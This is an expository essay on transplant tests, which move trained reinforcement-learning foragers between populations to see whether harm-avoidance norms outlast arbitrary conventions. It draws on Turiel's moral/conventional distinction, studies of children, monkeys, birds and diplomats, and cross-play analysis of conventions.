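# Moving Trained Agents Between Populations to Test Which Norms Are General

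## What the test is and what it is meant to detect

A transplant test takes an agent that learned its behaviour in one group, puts it into another group with different habits, and records which of its own habits it keeps. The agents are computer programs that learn by trial and error in a shared simulated world. Groups of such agents settle on many habits. Some are arbitrary, such as which side to pass on, and some prevent harm to other agents. While every agent stays in its original group, all members behave the same way, and an observer cannot tell the two kinds of habit apart or see what the behaviour depends on. Psychologists who study children have a similar problem separating moral rules from custom. They do this partly by checking whether people think a rule also holds in other places, and the transplant test looks for a counterpart in how an agent behaves.

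The test could use two populations of simulated foragers, each a set of agents that learned together. In the home population, every forager avoids red berries, although they are as nourishing as any others. Each forager also has a beam that can knock a rival off a bush and make it lose some of its berries, but foragers in the home population hardly ever fire it. The host population learned separately, and its members eat red berries, avoid blue ones, and fire at one another whenever that clears the way to a bush. The experimenter moves one forager, the newcomer, from home to host, then records how often it picks red berries and how much the others lose to its beam. If the newcomer soon eats red berries but still doesn't fire its beam, it has kept its restraint towards others but not its avoidance of red berries.

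The hosts have to differ from the newcomer on both points. If the hosts never fire, a newcomer that doesn't fire might just be fitting in.

### How a forager acquires a habit

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, built the world on which this example draws. Their foragers move about a grid, see it as coloured pixels, and start out knowing nothing. Each has a policy, a neural network that turns what the forager has just seen into probabilities for its next action: step, turn or fire. After every step the forager receives a reward, which is simply a number. A berry is worth 4. The sum of rewards over an episode is the return, and it is common to give later rewards less weight:

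$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point received 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point received now. Training adjusts the network towards actions that raised the return, and no one gives the forager a rule to follow.

One berry type in this world is poisonous. It tastes as good as the rest, but 100 steps after eating it the forager starts to get 1 point from each berry instead of 4. By then it has eaten many berries and is unlikely to work out which one did the damage. A taboo can help. In some runs, Köster and colleagues made any forager that ate the poisonous berry change colour to the others. When one forager shoots another, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. The shooter receives 35 points if the target is marked, for a net gain of 15, and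 nothing otherwise.

A home population can give a forager a reason to avoid food that is safe to eat. Suppose that eating a harmless berry also marks the eater, and that the berry brings 4 points while punishment takes away 35. The berry is then worth eating only if the chance of punishment is below 4/35, or about 11 per cent. If the forager moves to a population where nobody punishes eating that berry, the chance drops to zero and the forager no longer has a reason to avoid it. It may well keep avoiding the berry anyway, because the habit is stored in its network's weights, which move with it.

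### Conventions, sanctions and norms

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in 1969. He started from coordination problems, situations in which people gain by matching their actions and could do so in more than one way. To get one among the foragers, let the bushes be so stiff that it takes two foragers to strip one. Two foragers meet and each heads for a colour:

| | Second forager goes to red | Second forager goes to blue |
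|---|---|---|
| **First forager goes to red** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First forager goes to blue** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell gives the two foragers' payoffs. If both go to blue, neither gains by switching alone, and the same holds for red, so each combination is a Nash equilibrium. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) identifies Lewis's conventions with the equilibria of this game in which each player settles on one option, and adds that the full definition requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), everyone in the population conforms to the regularity, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences. Everyone also wants full conformity given that nearly everyone already conforms. There must be an alternative that people would have wanted in the same way had it been the established one, and nobody can follow both at once. Finally,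 all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Small neural networks presumably fail the last condition. The philosopher Tyler Burge offered a way around it, though he was writing about people. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, because the arbitrariness lies in their situation and history rather than in what they think. On that view, a forager can take part in a convention without any idea that it could have been different.

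The condition that nobody can follow both regularities matters more for the design of a transplant. A taboo on red and a taboo on blue are compatible, since a forager can avoid both colours if there are others to eat. A newcomer that avoided both would have kept its home rule and adopted the host's, but counting only red berries would reveal just one of the two. Stiff bushes remove this ambiguity because the newcomer has to go where the hosts go to work with them.

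Conventions of this kind hold without punishment, because a forager that goes to the wrong bush gets nothing. Many other rules need sanctions, which are responses that make an act less attractive, such as a frown or a beam. A norm is a shared classification of acts as acceptable or not, upheld by sanctions. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, since people who see someone break a convention will reproach or distrust the offender. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this need not happen, and that rational agents could keep up a convention without ever enforcing it.

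The berry taboo in Köster and colleagues' study is arbitrary, but it does not fit Lewis's definition of a convention, because a forager earns 15 points for each offender it hits and so has no reason to prefer that its neighbours conform. The need to match others, punishment, or both can therefore sustain an arbitrary habit. The difference matters after an agent moves to a new population, because a newcomer that keeps its old coordination habit loses berries at once, whereas one that keeps a taboo nobody else observes may lose very little.

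Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model people without rewards, as something like large language models that continue whatever pattern their memories and surroundings suggest. A convention is then a pattern that agents reproduce because of the weight of precedent. The test for a convention is a thought experiment in which an agent's memories of one action are replaced with memories of another, to see whether its behaviour changes to match. A transplant does something similar from outside, by surrounding the agent with new precedents. Leibo and colleagues also conjecture that new actors placed in a population will adopt its existing norms. They state this for norms in general and make no exception for norms against harm.

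### Silly rules and important rules

There are still reasons to expect one. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) call a rule important if one agent's compliance directly benefits another, as when a driver keeps to the speed limit, and silly if compliance brings nobody else any direct material benefit. Their example of silly rules is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers of their arrows, keep the finished arrows warm, and carry far more than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, they took 402 arrows and used 9. The ethnographers could find no practical point in much of this, but the villagers still treat it as a rule, and they mock the one man who makes his arrows too long and decorates them with bright feathers.

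"Silly" describes the payoffs, and the Awá themselves attach a good deal of meaning to how a man makes arrows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also argue that silly rules benefit the group as a whole. Members of a group depend on bystanders to punish offenders, and each extra rule gives them another chance to see whether bystanders still do. They simulated groups of 100 agents that still had enough punishers, but whose members had suddenly become less confident of this. When nine in ten interactions concerned silly rules, and signalling a readiness to punish reduced an agent's payoff only slightly, about three quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps. When signalling reduced payoffs more, having many silly rules could cause a group to collapse.

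They say that important rules are likely to differ between groups only when something causes the difference, while silly rules can differ for any reason or none. They warn that an AI system that overlooks this will misjudge which rules to expect in a new place. A transplanted forager that had learned the distinction would expect its hosts to have different rules about food, but would still be disposed not to shoot anyone.

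Training may not produce such a forager. Köster and colleagues point out that an agent which has not worked out which berry is poisonous cannot tell a taboo on that berry from a taboo on a harmless one, because eating either gets it shot. The same reasoning applies to firing the beam. If the home population taught restraint only by punishing those who fired, then restraint depends on punishment just as the red-berry taboo does, and one would expect an agent to lose both together.

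### Turiel's criteria

The payoffs show which rules protect others, but whether anyone treats those rules differently is a psychological question. The usual way to study it comes from Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist who began this work in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, a researcher in this tradition describes a misdeed, such as one child pushing another off a swing, and asks whether it was wrong. The researcher then asks whether it would be wrong at a school in another country, at a school with no rule against it, or if the principal said there was no such rule, and why it is wrong.

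Someone who thinks the push is wrong everywhere, and regardless of what the principal says, is treating it as a moral matter and will usually cite harm, injustice or a violation of rights to explain why. People judge conventions differently. In an example from *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, young children think it is fine to call a teacher by first name if the teacher agrees or the school allows it. Seriousness is another criterion, since people tend to regard moral offences as worse. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside generality and independence from authority, and uses the contrast between morality and convention to build control questions for language models. Psychologists and philosophers still argue over whether these criteria identify moral judgement.

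Turiel's scheme has a third domain besides the moral and the conventional. Nucci and Turiel (1976), in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, called it psychological, and researchers in the tradition later used it for prudential rules, which protect only the person who follows them. The poison taboo is a prudential rule. Köster and colleagues class it as important because it affects welfare, but it protects only the eater, so a newcomer that keeps avoiding poison among strangers is being prudent, which doesn't show how it treats others. Holding fire can also be prudent, because in their world an agent loses 20 points for firing the beam at an unmarked forager. A test of harm avoidance therefore has to reward firing, so that self-interest can't explain an agent's restraint.

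### From judgements to conduct

Turiel's test of generality carries over directly to trained agents. His interviewer asks a child to imagine another school, and the experimenter moves the agent to a different population. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* (Deutchman and Yang, 2026) describes a theory by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri that is even closer to what a transplant manipulates. In her theory, people follow a social norm on condition that others follow it and expect them to, but they follow a moral norm regardless. Moving an agent to a new population simultaneously changes what others do and what they expect.

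To test whether a norm is independent of authority, the experimenter has to vary the sanctions separately from the company. The pattern of sanctions is the nearest thing to an authority in the foragers' world, and an ordinary transplant changes the sanctions and the company together, so it cannot show which of them an agent was responding to. The experimenter could run the same hosts once with punishment for firing, once with none, and once with punishment for holding back, or switch off the punishments at home without moving anyone. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests using this kind of variation to assess intrinsic motivation, which it measures by how strongly compliance depends on outside reward. An agent whose restraint barely changes across the three runs is not holding back to avoid punishment by the hosts.

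Seriousness corresponds at best loosely to how much reward an agent will give up to follow a rule, and justification has no counterpart, at least for foragers that cannot speak.

Testing conduct instead of judgement therefore loses information. A child who calls pushing wrong is also making a claim about what other children may do, whereas a forager that keeps its beam idle makes no such claim and may have no sense of a rule. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* gives the example of female fruit flies that watch another female mate and then prefer males of the same colour. The preference spreads and becomes a local tradition, but few people would say the flies have a norm. Conduct can also fail to reflect a judgement that someone does hold, since people often do what they themselves think is wrong.

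Some of the missing information can be recovered. An experimenter can watch whether the newcomer punishes hosts who injure one another, which is closer to holding others to a rule. Children's enforcement does distinguish moral from conventional rules. According to *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, three-year-olds enforce moral rules on insiders and outsiders alike, but conventional rules only on members of their own group. Agents that run on a large language model can also answer questions. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), researchers asked models whether it is right to report someone, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would. The separate questions show where a model's verdict differs from its stated choice, although the model may not act as it says it would.

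### The four possible outcomes

With two habits to watch, each of which the newcomer can keep or drop, a transplant can end in four ways.

| Restraint with the beam | Avoidance of red berries | What it suggests at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | The newcomer carries its habits with it and does not adjust to the hosts |
| Dropped | Dropped | The newcomer follows local practice, in harm as in diet |
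| Kept | Dropped | Harm avoidance is more general than the convention, as Turiel's criterion would have it |
| Dropped | Kept | Restraint depended on conditions at home, while the taboo had become a fixed habit |

A newcomer that keeps both its restraint and its diet may be unable to change, either because the experimenter froze its network before the move or because it cannot tell what the hosts are doing. Even if it can change, persistence is weak evidence that a norm is general, because people also keep many conventions. Deutchman and Yang, for example, describe saying "please" and "thank you" as a custom that people have thoroughly internalized.

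The conjecture of Leibo and colleagues predicts that agents will drop both habits after the move. We would also expect this if the same punishments had taught both habits. The result would be discouraging for anyone who thought the agents' peaceful behavior in their home population reflected a lasting disposition.

If a newcomer starts shooting but still refuses red berries, there is a mundane explanation to rule out first. The newcomer may have given up whichever habit lost it more reward. Restraint loses it a lot of reward when its hosts fire freely, while avoiding red berries loses it almost none when the field is full of other berries.

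The same explanation could also account for the result that the test is meant to detect. Suppose the hosts strip their bushes in pairs and rarely come within range of one another. A newcomer will then go hungry if it avoids red, but never firing will make little difference to it. It will drop the taboo and keep the restraint, as a moral agent would, but for reasons unrelated to harm.

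## What happens when people and animals change groups

The expectation that harm avoidance will outlast a convention comes from interviews in which children only imagined another school. Later researchers watched children enforce rules on strangers, asked adults about more serious harms than pushing, and took similar questions to India and Brazil. Their results fit Turiel's pattern less closely than the early interviews did. There is also evidence from monkeys, birds and diplomats that actually changed groups, but most of it concerns food and parking rather than harm.

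### Asking children about other schools

Turiel studied under the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that children under about six call an act wrong because people get punished for it. If Kohlberg was right, a child that young should see no difference between hitting and chewing gum in class if adults punish both, and neither should a forager that learns only from being shot.

Turiel disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and his collaborators asked children about hitting, stealing, breaking other people's things, chewing gum and speaking without raising a hand. By age four, most children treated the first three as moral by his criteria and the last two as conventional. Their reasons for not chewing gum were the teacher's orders, other people's expectations or the threat of punishment.

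*Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) cites studies that found much the same pattern among Ijo children in Nigeria, preschoolers in Hong Kong and autistic children. Psychopaths are the well-known exception. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair interviewed men imprisoned for murder or manslaughter. Those diagnosed with psychopathy responded alike to moral and conventional misdeeds, while the other prisoners answered like ordinary adults.

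### Three-year-olds and a foreign puppet

Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) point out in *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation* that a child who says something would be wrong may just dislike it. They therefore gave 64 three-year-olds a chance to object, rather than asking them what would be wrong. The child, an experimenter and a puppet called Max wore matching bracelets and called themselves Daxos. Another puppet, Henri, had a different bracelet and a French accent, and introduced himself as a Fendi from very far away.

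Each child watched one of the puppets do four things. In the game tasks, the experimenter showed a way to play, such as pushing a block across a board with a suction cup until it fell into a gutter. The puppet then tilted the board so the block slid in. In the moral tasks, the experimenter made something, such as a drawing or a clay face, and the puppet destroyed it while the experimenter was looking away. The table gives the average number of tasks, out of four, in which children protested.

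| | Max, from the child's group | Henri, the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| **Played the game another way** | 1.81 | 0.56 |
| **Destroyed what the experimenter had made** | 1.81 | 1.75 |

Schmidt and colleagues repeated the game tasks with 32 more children, this time without Henri's accent or the experimenter's introductory phrase, "We do it like this!" The accent might have made the children think that Henri couldn't understand the game, and the phrase might have made them think that "we" didn't include him. The gap remained after both were removed, at 2.06 protests against 0.75.

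This is good evidence that children's conduct follows Turiel's pattern, at an age when they are only beginning to enforce rules. But the children also corrected both puppets equally often for pushing on a music box instead of turning its crank. They applied this practical rule to everyone, just as they did the rule against wrecking things, so a rule isn't moral just because it applies to everyone.

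The victim was also always the experimenter, a fellow Daxo. The children held outsiders to the rule against harm, but they never had the chance to protect one, and Schmidt and colleagues leave open whether they would have. Protecting outsiders matters more for a transplanted agent, because everyone it might hurt in its new group is a stranger to it.

### Harm that people excuse

Kelly and colleagues suspected that the interview results depended partly on the use of mild examples. Researchers had described schoolyard misdeeds even to the murderers in Blair's study. Kelly and colleagues gave harsher cases to 1,635 adults online, each of whom read two versions of one story. In one story, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy, either against the law and her principal's orders or with permission. Six of the nine sets of stories varied permission in this way, and the table shows how many people called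 the act OK.

| Act | When permitted | When prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing commandos in a mock interrogation | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Other stories varied the time and place. Many people thought whipping a drunken sailor was acceptable for a ship's officer 300 years ago, but not for one in 2004. Eleven per cent thought slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and seven per cent thought it was OK in the American South.

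Some of these figures are stronger evidence against Turiel than others. About nine in ten people rejected slavery in both settings, and 86 per cent rejected hair-pulling, a schoolyard offence, even with permission. The large shifts came in cases where the harm had a purpose, such as discipline or training. Permission also determines whether a character is disobeying someone. A person who sees nothing wrong with spanking might still object when a teacher spanks a boy after her principal has told her not to. That person's two answers would differ, but the difference wouldn't show that a rule against harm depends on authority. The order in which people read the two versions also affected their answers to most of the stories, and Kelly and colleagues were unsure how to interpret this.

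The psychologists Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza published a critique, which Stich, Fessler and Kelly answered in *On the Morality of Harm*. In 1991, Turiel and two colleagues had already limited their prototype of a moral offence to harm "in the absence of strong conflicting concerns", which would exclude most of the table. That defence narrows the prototype's scope, because a good deal of the harm people do has some further aim. The philosopher Victor Kumar argues that the criteria need to go together only in most cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the matter as unsettled. It also cites a 2015 study by Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and others in which people judged harmful acts less bad if they happened long ago or far away.

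Researchers designing a transplant can avoid part of this dispute by choosing a harm that benefits only the agent inflicting it, such as a forager shooting a rival to reach a bush. If the hosts also used their beams to punish, a newcomer that started firing might be punishing as the hosts do, which many of the adults in Kelly and colleagues' survey would have excused.

### Harmless acts that people condemn everywhere

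The distinction between morality and custom can also fail if people treat rules that prevent no harm as binding on everyone. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues (1987) compared orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar with Christians and Jews in Chicago. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both groups condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog. Only the Indians condemned an eldest son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died, and their answers suggested that they saw this as a moral offence rather than a breach of custom.

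Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about consequences. The Indian participants believed that the son's meal would deprive his father's soul of salvation, so they saw it as harming the father. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (1993) therefore asked people directly whether anyone was hurt, using stories such as one about a family that cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it. People in Recife, a poor city in northern Brazil, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral offences. Richer and poorer people in the same city differed even more.

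Haidt asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether the custom would be wrong in a foreign country that practised it. Turiel's school does not accept punishment as a criterion, because people also punish breaches of convention, and Haidt left out the question about authority. The objection matters less for a transplant, since the question about foreign countries is the relevant one. Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues later combined Haidt's kind of story with questions much closer to Turiel's. Their participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they called harmless.

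Edward Royzman and colleagues offered another explanation in 2014. Judging that pyjamas at work would be fine in a society that had agreed to them requires imagining that society. People who scored low on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to keep calling the pyjamas wrong. Royzman's group suggested that this could explain the differences Haidt found between rich and poor, but they did not compare rich and poor participants.

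A rule can also meet one of Turiel's criteria but not another. Orthodox Jewish children in the United States said that no authority could lift certain religious rules, yet did not extend those rules to everyone. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found the same split when American students judged disgusting table manners, such as a dinner guest spitting in his water before drinking it. Nichols attributed the result to disgust. When Royzman and colleagues repeated the spitting story, 71 per cent of participants thought that the spitting affected the other guests badly, and perceived harm predicted the answers better than sensitivity to disgust did. Whatever the cause, people can believe that no authority could lift a rule and still apply it only to their own group. So if a newcomer drops a rule after joining a different group, that does not show that it had followed the rule only because an authority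 required it.

The dispute over the Hindu son is easier to settle in a simulation, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows that avoiding red berries protects nobody. But the experimenter can't tell from the payoffs alone what a forager's network has learned to predict about red berries.

### Monkeys and birds in new groups

Male vervet monkeys leave the group they were born in, which let van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten observe something close to a transplant in South Africa for *Potent Social Learning and Conformity Shape a Wild Primate's Foraging Decisions* (2013). The researchers gave wild groups pink and blue corn, with one colour made bitter, and the monkeys learned to avoid that colour. Months later, the researchers offered both colours without the bitterness. The monkeys kept their preference, though it was now as arbitrary as the foragers' taboo on red berries. Of 27 infants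 that had never eaten corn, 26 started with the colour their mother preferred, according to the University of St Andrews' *Case Study 4*.

Ten male monkeys moved to a group that preferred food of the other colour. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* reports that nine switched as soon as no higher-ranking monkey was at the food to stop them from choosing. The tenth, who did not switch, had become the top-ranking animal in his new group, according to the University of St Andrews' *Culture vultures*.

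A newcomer might copy residents because they know which local food is good, or because fitting in helps it get accepted. The tenth male fits the second explanation, since he already had his rank, but he is a single case. A migrating male enters a new place and a new group at the same time, so the observations cannot separate the two explanations.

For *Immigrant birds learn from socially observed differences in payoffs*, Chimento, Alarcón-Nieto and Aplin (2024) kept 144 wild-caught great tits in 18 groups of eight. Each group had a puzzle box whose door slid left or right to give food, and a trained bird that demonstrated one side. The other birds used the demonstrated side in 97 per cent of their solutions. The researchers then swapped two birds between groups with opposite habits. Some newcomers moved to an aviary that looked like a different kind of forest, and for some the hosts' side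 now gave better food. The table shows how often newcomers used the hosts' side over the next 14 days.

| | Same kind of surroundings | Different surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| **Both sides give the same food** | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| **Hosts' side gives better food** | 67.6% | 84.9% |

Joining a new group hardly changed the birds' habits by itself. There were only 33 newcomers, and the most active ones dominate these percentages. Counting every bird equally raises the lowest figure to 21 per cent, but the large effect of better food remains. *Social learning is triggered by environmental cues in immigrant birds*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that earlier fieldwork could not separate the effect of a new group from that of a new place. It also cautions that other species may differ. Chimento and colleagues mention that some wild female chimpanzees adopted their new group's way of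 cracking nuts even when it was less effective than their own, while some captive chimpanzees kept their old diet after a move.

An arbitrary habit can therefore disappear almost at once or last for weeks, depending on how much of a disadvantage it is and what has changed besides the group. In a simulation, the experimenter can keep the terrain the same and replace only the other agents.

The result also depends on when it is measured. On the first day after the swap, the estimated chance that a newcomer would use the side its hosts used, where the food was better, was 90 per cent in different surroundings and 50 per cent in familiar ones. Most of the slower birds switched later. Some of them may have discovered the better food by trying the other side themselves, and *The illusion of conformity* warns that such independent learning can be mistaken for social influence.

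Newcomers can also change their hosts. *Role of immigrant males and muzzle contacts* describes five groups of wild vervets that were given an unfamiliar food. In two of the groups, immigrant males brought the habit of eating it from their previous group. If hosts keep learning during a transplant, they may adopt the newcomer's habit, and an observer could mistake this for persistence.

None of these habits involves avoiding harm to others. The nearest case is a troop of wild baboons whose most dominant males stole infected human food and died of tuberculosis. The troop became less aggressive and, according to *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development*, stayed that way as new males joined in later years. The newcomers apparently picked up restraint from the troop, as Leibo and colleagues' conjecture would predict. A test of harm avoidance would have to move a peaceful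 male into a violent troop, and this case doesn't show that he would stay peaceful there.

### Diplomats in New York

Until 2002, diplomatic immunity protected United Nations officials in Manhattan from parking enforcement, so officials from all over the world could ignore the same rules without penalty. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used the officials' unpaid parking violations to measure the norms they had brought with them. Diplomats from countries that surveys rank as more corrupt had significantly more unpaid violations. *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of the paper, adds that these differences persisted over time, so life in New York did not quickly erase them.

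Diplomats are a less clear test than foragers because they still work for their own government, among colleagues from home who may keep the home norm alive, while a forager that moves alone has no such companions. The earlier version also reports more violations by officials from countries where popular views of the United States are less favourable, so some of the illegal parking may have expressed an attitude towards the hosts. Parking rules also combine conventions that can be arbitrary, such as which side of the street people may park on, with rules that protect others, such as the ban on parking in front of a fire hydrant.

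In 2002 the authorities gained the power to confiscate offenders' diplomatic plates, and unpaid violations dropped sharply. Fisman and Miguel conclude that norms and enforcement both matter, and that enforcement was especially important in this setting. Someone who started counting violations after the change might have credited the diplomats with a respect for parking rules that they had not shown before. Similarly, almost any newcomer would look peaceful among hosts that shoot any forager that fires first. If the hosts punished eating red berries, an experimenter could not tell whether the newcomer was ready to give up its taboo against eating them.

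## Training populations with different conventions and moving agents between them

Vervets and diplomats moved between existing groups, but an experimenter working with simulated agents first has to create groups with different habits. The easiest way is to run the same training several times from different random starting points. In some games this produces groups with conflicting habits, but in others every group develops the same habit, so moving an agent between them would test nothing.

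### Why separate runs settle on different habits

The stiff bushes, which take two foragers to strip, show how chance selects a convention. Suppose the first forager goes to the red bush with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. They get 1 point each if they meet, so each can expect

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

points. A small increase in $p$ changes this sum by $2q-1$ times the increase. The first forager therefore gains by going to red more often if the second goes there more than half the time, and by going to blue more often if it doesn't. The same holds for the second forager. If both start slightly above one half, training pushes them up together until they always go to red. If both start slightly below, they end at blue. The two outcomes pay the same, and only the random weights with which the networks began decide between them.

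An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. Red and blue have basins of equal size here, so about half the runs should end at each. In other games, the basins differ in size. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained pairs of agents on a grid with two plants and a stag. A plant gives 1 point to whoever steps on it. The stag gives 5 points to each agent if both step on it at the same moment, and otherwise nothing. An untrained partner hardly ever arrives at the right moment, so going for the stag early in training rarely earns anything, and both agents learn to collect plants. No pair learned to hunt the stag, although hunting it together earns more points.

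To get hunters, the researchers changed the rewards during training so that plants were worth nothing and reaching the stag alone earned 0.1 points. More runs with the original rewards would probably not have helped. The researchers then used the hunters as partners in the original game. Someone who needs both peaceful and violent foragers may also have to change the rewards, since random starting points might only produce one kind.

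### A transplant between left-hand and right-hand traffic

Lerer and Peysakhovich also carried out a complete transplant in a traffic game. Ten agents start at random places on the edge of a grid. At each step, an agent moves in one of four directions or stands still. It knows where its goal is and sees nearby agents. An agent earns 1 point and gets a new goal when it reaches its goal, loses 0.1 points when it hits a wall, and loses 5 when it hits another agent. Because training could get stuck with agents that never moved, the researchers raised the collision penalty gradually over the first half of the 800,000 training episodes.

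The researchers trained 20 populations of agents. Some learned to keep left and the others to keep right, although the rewards favoured neither side. They then placed one agent from one population among nine from another. Newcomers did well among hosts that drove on the same side as they did, and worse among hosts that drove on the other side. The researchers call the two conventions incompatible, meaning that an agent following one among partners following the other could do better by changing its behaviour.

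The newcomer could not learn after the move, so it was bound to keep its old habit. The experiment measures how much conflicting conventions hurt performance, but it does not test whether an agent that could learn would adopt the new population's convention.

It also shows how a difference in convention can look like a failure to avoid harm. Every agent in both kinds of population had learned to avoid collisions. A newcomer on the wrong side of the road presumably still collides more often, and each collision loses a host 5 points. Anyone who measured harm avoidance by the hosts' losses would conclude that the newcomer had become careless. The foragers' two habits are easier to separate, because a newcomer that goes to the wrong bush wastes a partner's time but doesn't shoot anyone.

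Lerer and Peysakhovich repaired the mismatch by giving a new agent a few observations of the hosts before it entered their traffic. Each observation records a situation and what a host did in it. The new agent trained with copies of itself as before, but with an extra term in the quantity that training maximises:

$$J(\pi) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, the sum runs over the observed pairs of situation $s$ and action $a$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the observations count. If the agent would take an observed action with 90 per cent probability, the logarithm is about –0.1. At 1 per cent it is about –4.6, so training pushes the agent away from policies that give the hosts' actions a low probability.

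Twenty observations, two for each of the ten drivers, were enough to bring the agent's score close to that of an agent trained with the hosts. An agent that only imitated the same observations drove badly. Twenty examples are too few to teach an agent to drive, but they can determine which of two ways of driving it learns in training. The result also confirms that the earlier newcomers could drive well and did poorly because they had learned to drive on the wrong side.

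The paper proves a related result for a simpler form of learning, in which two players take turns switching to the best reply to each other. The result applies to games where a player has more reason to follow a convention the more consistently its partner follows it. If the players begin by copying the observed actions, they reach the observed convention from every starting point that would have led there without copying and, with the right observation, from some that would not have.

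However, permanently holding an agent to its observations can create new equilibria. Suppose five agents each earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice, and one of them must always choose A. The other four can still settle on B, where each earns 3 points and would earn only 1 by switching. A newcomer with a frozen network is like the agent that must choose A, so the hosts may have no reason to follow it even if they keep learning.

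There are only two sides of the road to drive on, so two runs will often settle on the same one by chance. If both sides are equally likely, the probability that five runs all choose the same side is 1/16. There are many more possible languages. In another of the paper's games, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and tells a listener by sending one of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, and speakers and listeners from separate runs did poorly together.

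### The cross-play matrix

Agents are in self-play when they play with copies of themselves or with the partners they trained with, and in cross-play when they come from separate runs. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, arrange the scores in a cross-play matrix:

$$X_{ij} = J(\pi_i, \pi_j)$$

Each entry is the expected return when the policy from run $i$ meets the policy from run $j$. Suppose five runs of the stiff-bush game give these scores, in bushes stripped per episode:

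| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Run 2** | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Run 3** | 1 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| **Run 4** | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| **Run 5** | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 9.8. Pairs from different runs average 3.9, but no single pair scores close to that. Agents from runs 1 and 2 work well together, as do agents from runs 3, 4 and 5, and these pairs average 8.75. Pairs that mix the two groups average about 0.7. Evidently the agents in runs 1 and 2 settled on one colour and those in runs 3, 4 and 5 settled on the other.

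For a transplant experiment, this pattern matters more than the averages. Moving a forager from run 1 to run 3 changes both its companions and their convention. Moving it to run 2, where the convention is the same, changes only its companions, so the small drop from 10 to 9 comes from meeting strangers. Without the second move, an experimenter could mistake the effect of unfamiliar partners for the effect of an unfamiliar convention.

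Sriraman and colleagues let a program find the groups. One of their methods compares the rows of the matrix and puts runs together if they score alike with the same partners. The other looks for a simpler matrix that reproduces the scores:

$$X \approx Z W Z^{\top}$$

$Z$ records how strongly each run belongs to each convention, and $W$ gives the score of two agents that share one. For the foragers, assigning runs 1 and 2 wholly to the first convention and the rest to the second gives scores of 9.5 and 9 within the groups and 0 between them, which is close to the real table. With both methods, the researcher must choose the number of conventions. The second method also assumes that any two agents that follow the same convention score well together, which is false when a task has distinct roles. For example, two foragers that both learned to hold the branch while the other picks would follow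 the same convention but get no food.

Some conventions turn up in many more runs than others. Sriraman and colleagues correct for this when they train an agent to cooperate with strangers, by drawing a convention first and then a partner that follows it. In a game with a badly skewed set of partners, this raised scores by up to 40 per cent. Host populations for a transplanted agent should be chosen the same way. If 18 of 20 populations eat red berries, a randomly chosen home and host will usually share a convention.

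Scores alone can't show every difference between populations, and the paper lists its reliance on them as a main limitation. The red-berry taboo lowers a forager's score so little that populations with and without it would look like one group in the matrix, so the experimenter also has to tabulate what the foragers eat.

The games in *ConventionPlay* also give both partners the same reward, so one number per pair is enough. Foragers that can fire beams at each other can gain by making others lose. A newcomer that reaches every bush by shooting the hosts might have an excellent score, and only a second matrix, with the hosts' losses, would show the harm.

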